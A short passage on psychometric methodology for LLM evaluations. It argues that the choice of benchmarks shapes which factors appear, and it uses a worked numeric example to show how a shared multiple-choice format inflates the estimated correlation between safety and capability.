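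The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor behind ten popular capability benchmarks, all with loadings above 0.76, but none of the ten was a safety test. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' set, five of the eight benchmarks test the refusal of harmful requests, so a strong refusal factor was likely from the start. A real trait cannot appear as a factor if only one benchmark measures it.

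A good fit does not prove that the model has removed the error either. Suppose that several capability tests and several safety tests are all multiple choice. In every score, the intended trait makes up 50% of the variance, skill with the format 20% and noise 30%, and the true correlation between safety and capability, φ, is 0.5. Tests of the same trait then correlate at 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, and tests of different traits at 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. A two-trait model fits these correlations perfectly but estimates φ as 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. It passes every check of fit because the format affects all the tests equally and its effect is included in both estimated traits. If open-ended tests of both traits were added, as in the multitrait-multimethod design, the format would no longer affect all the tests equally.
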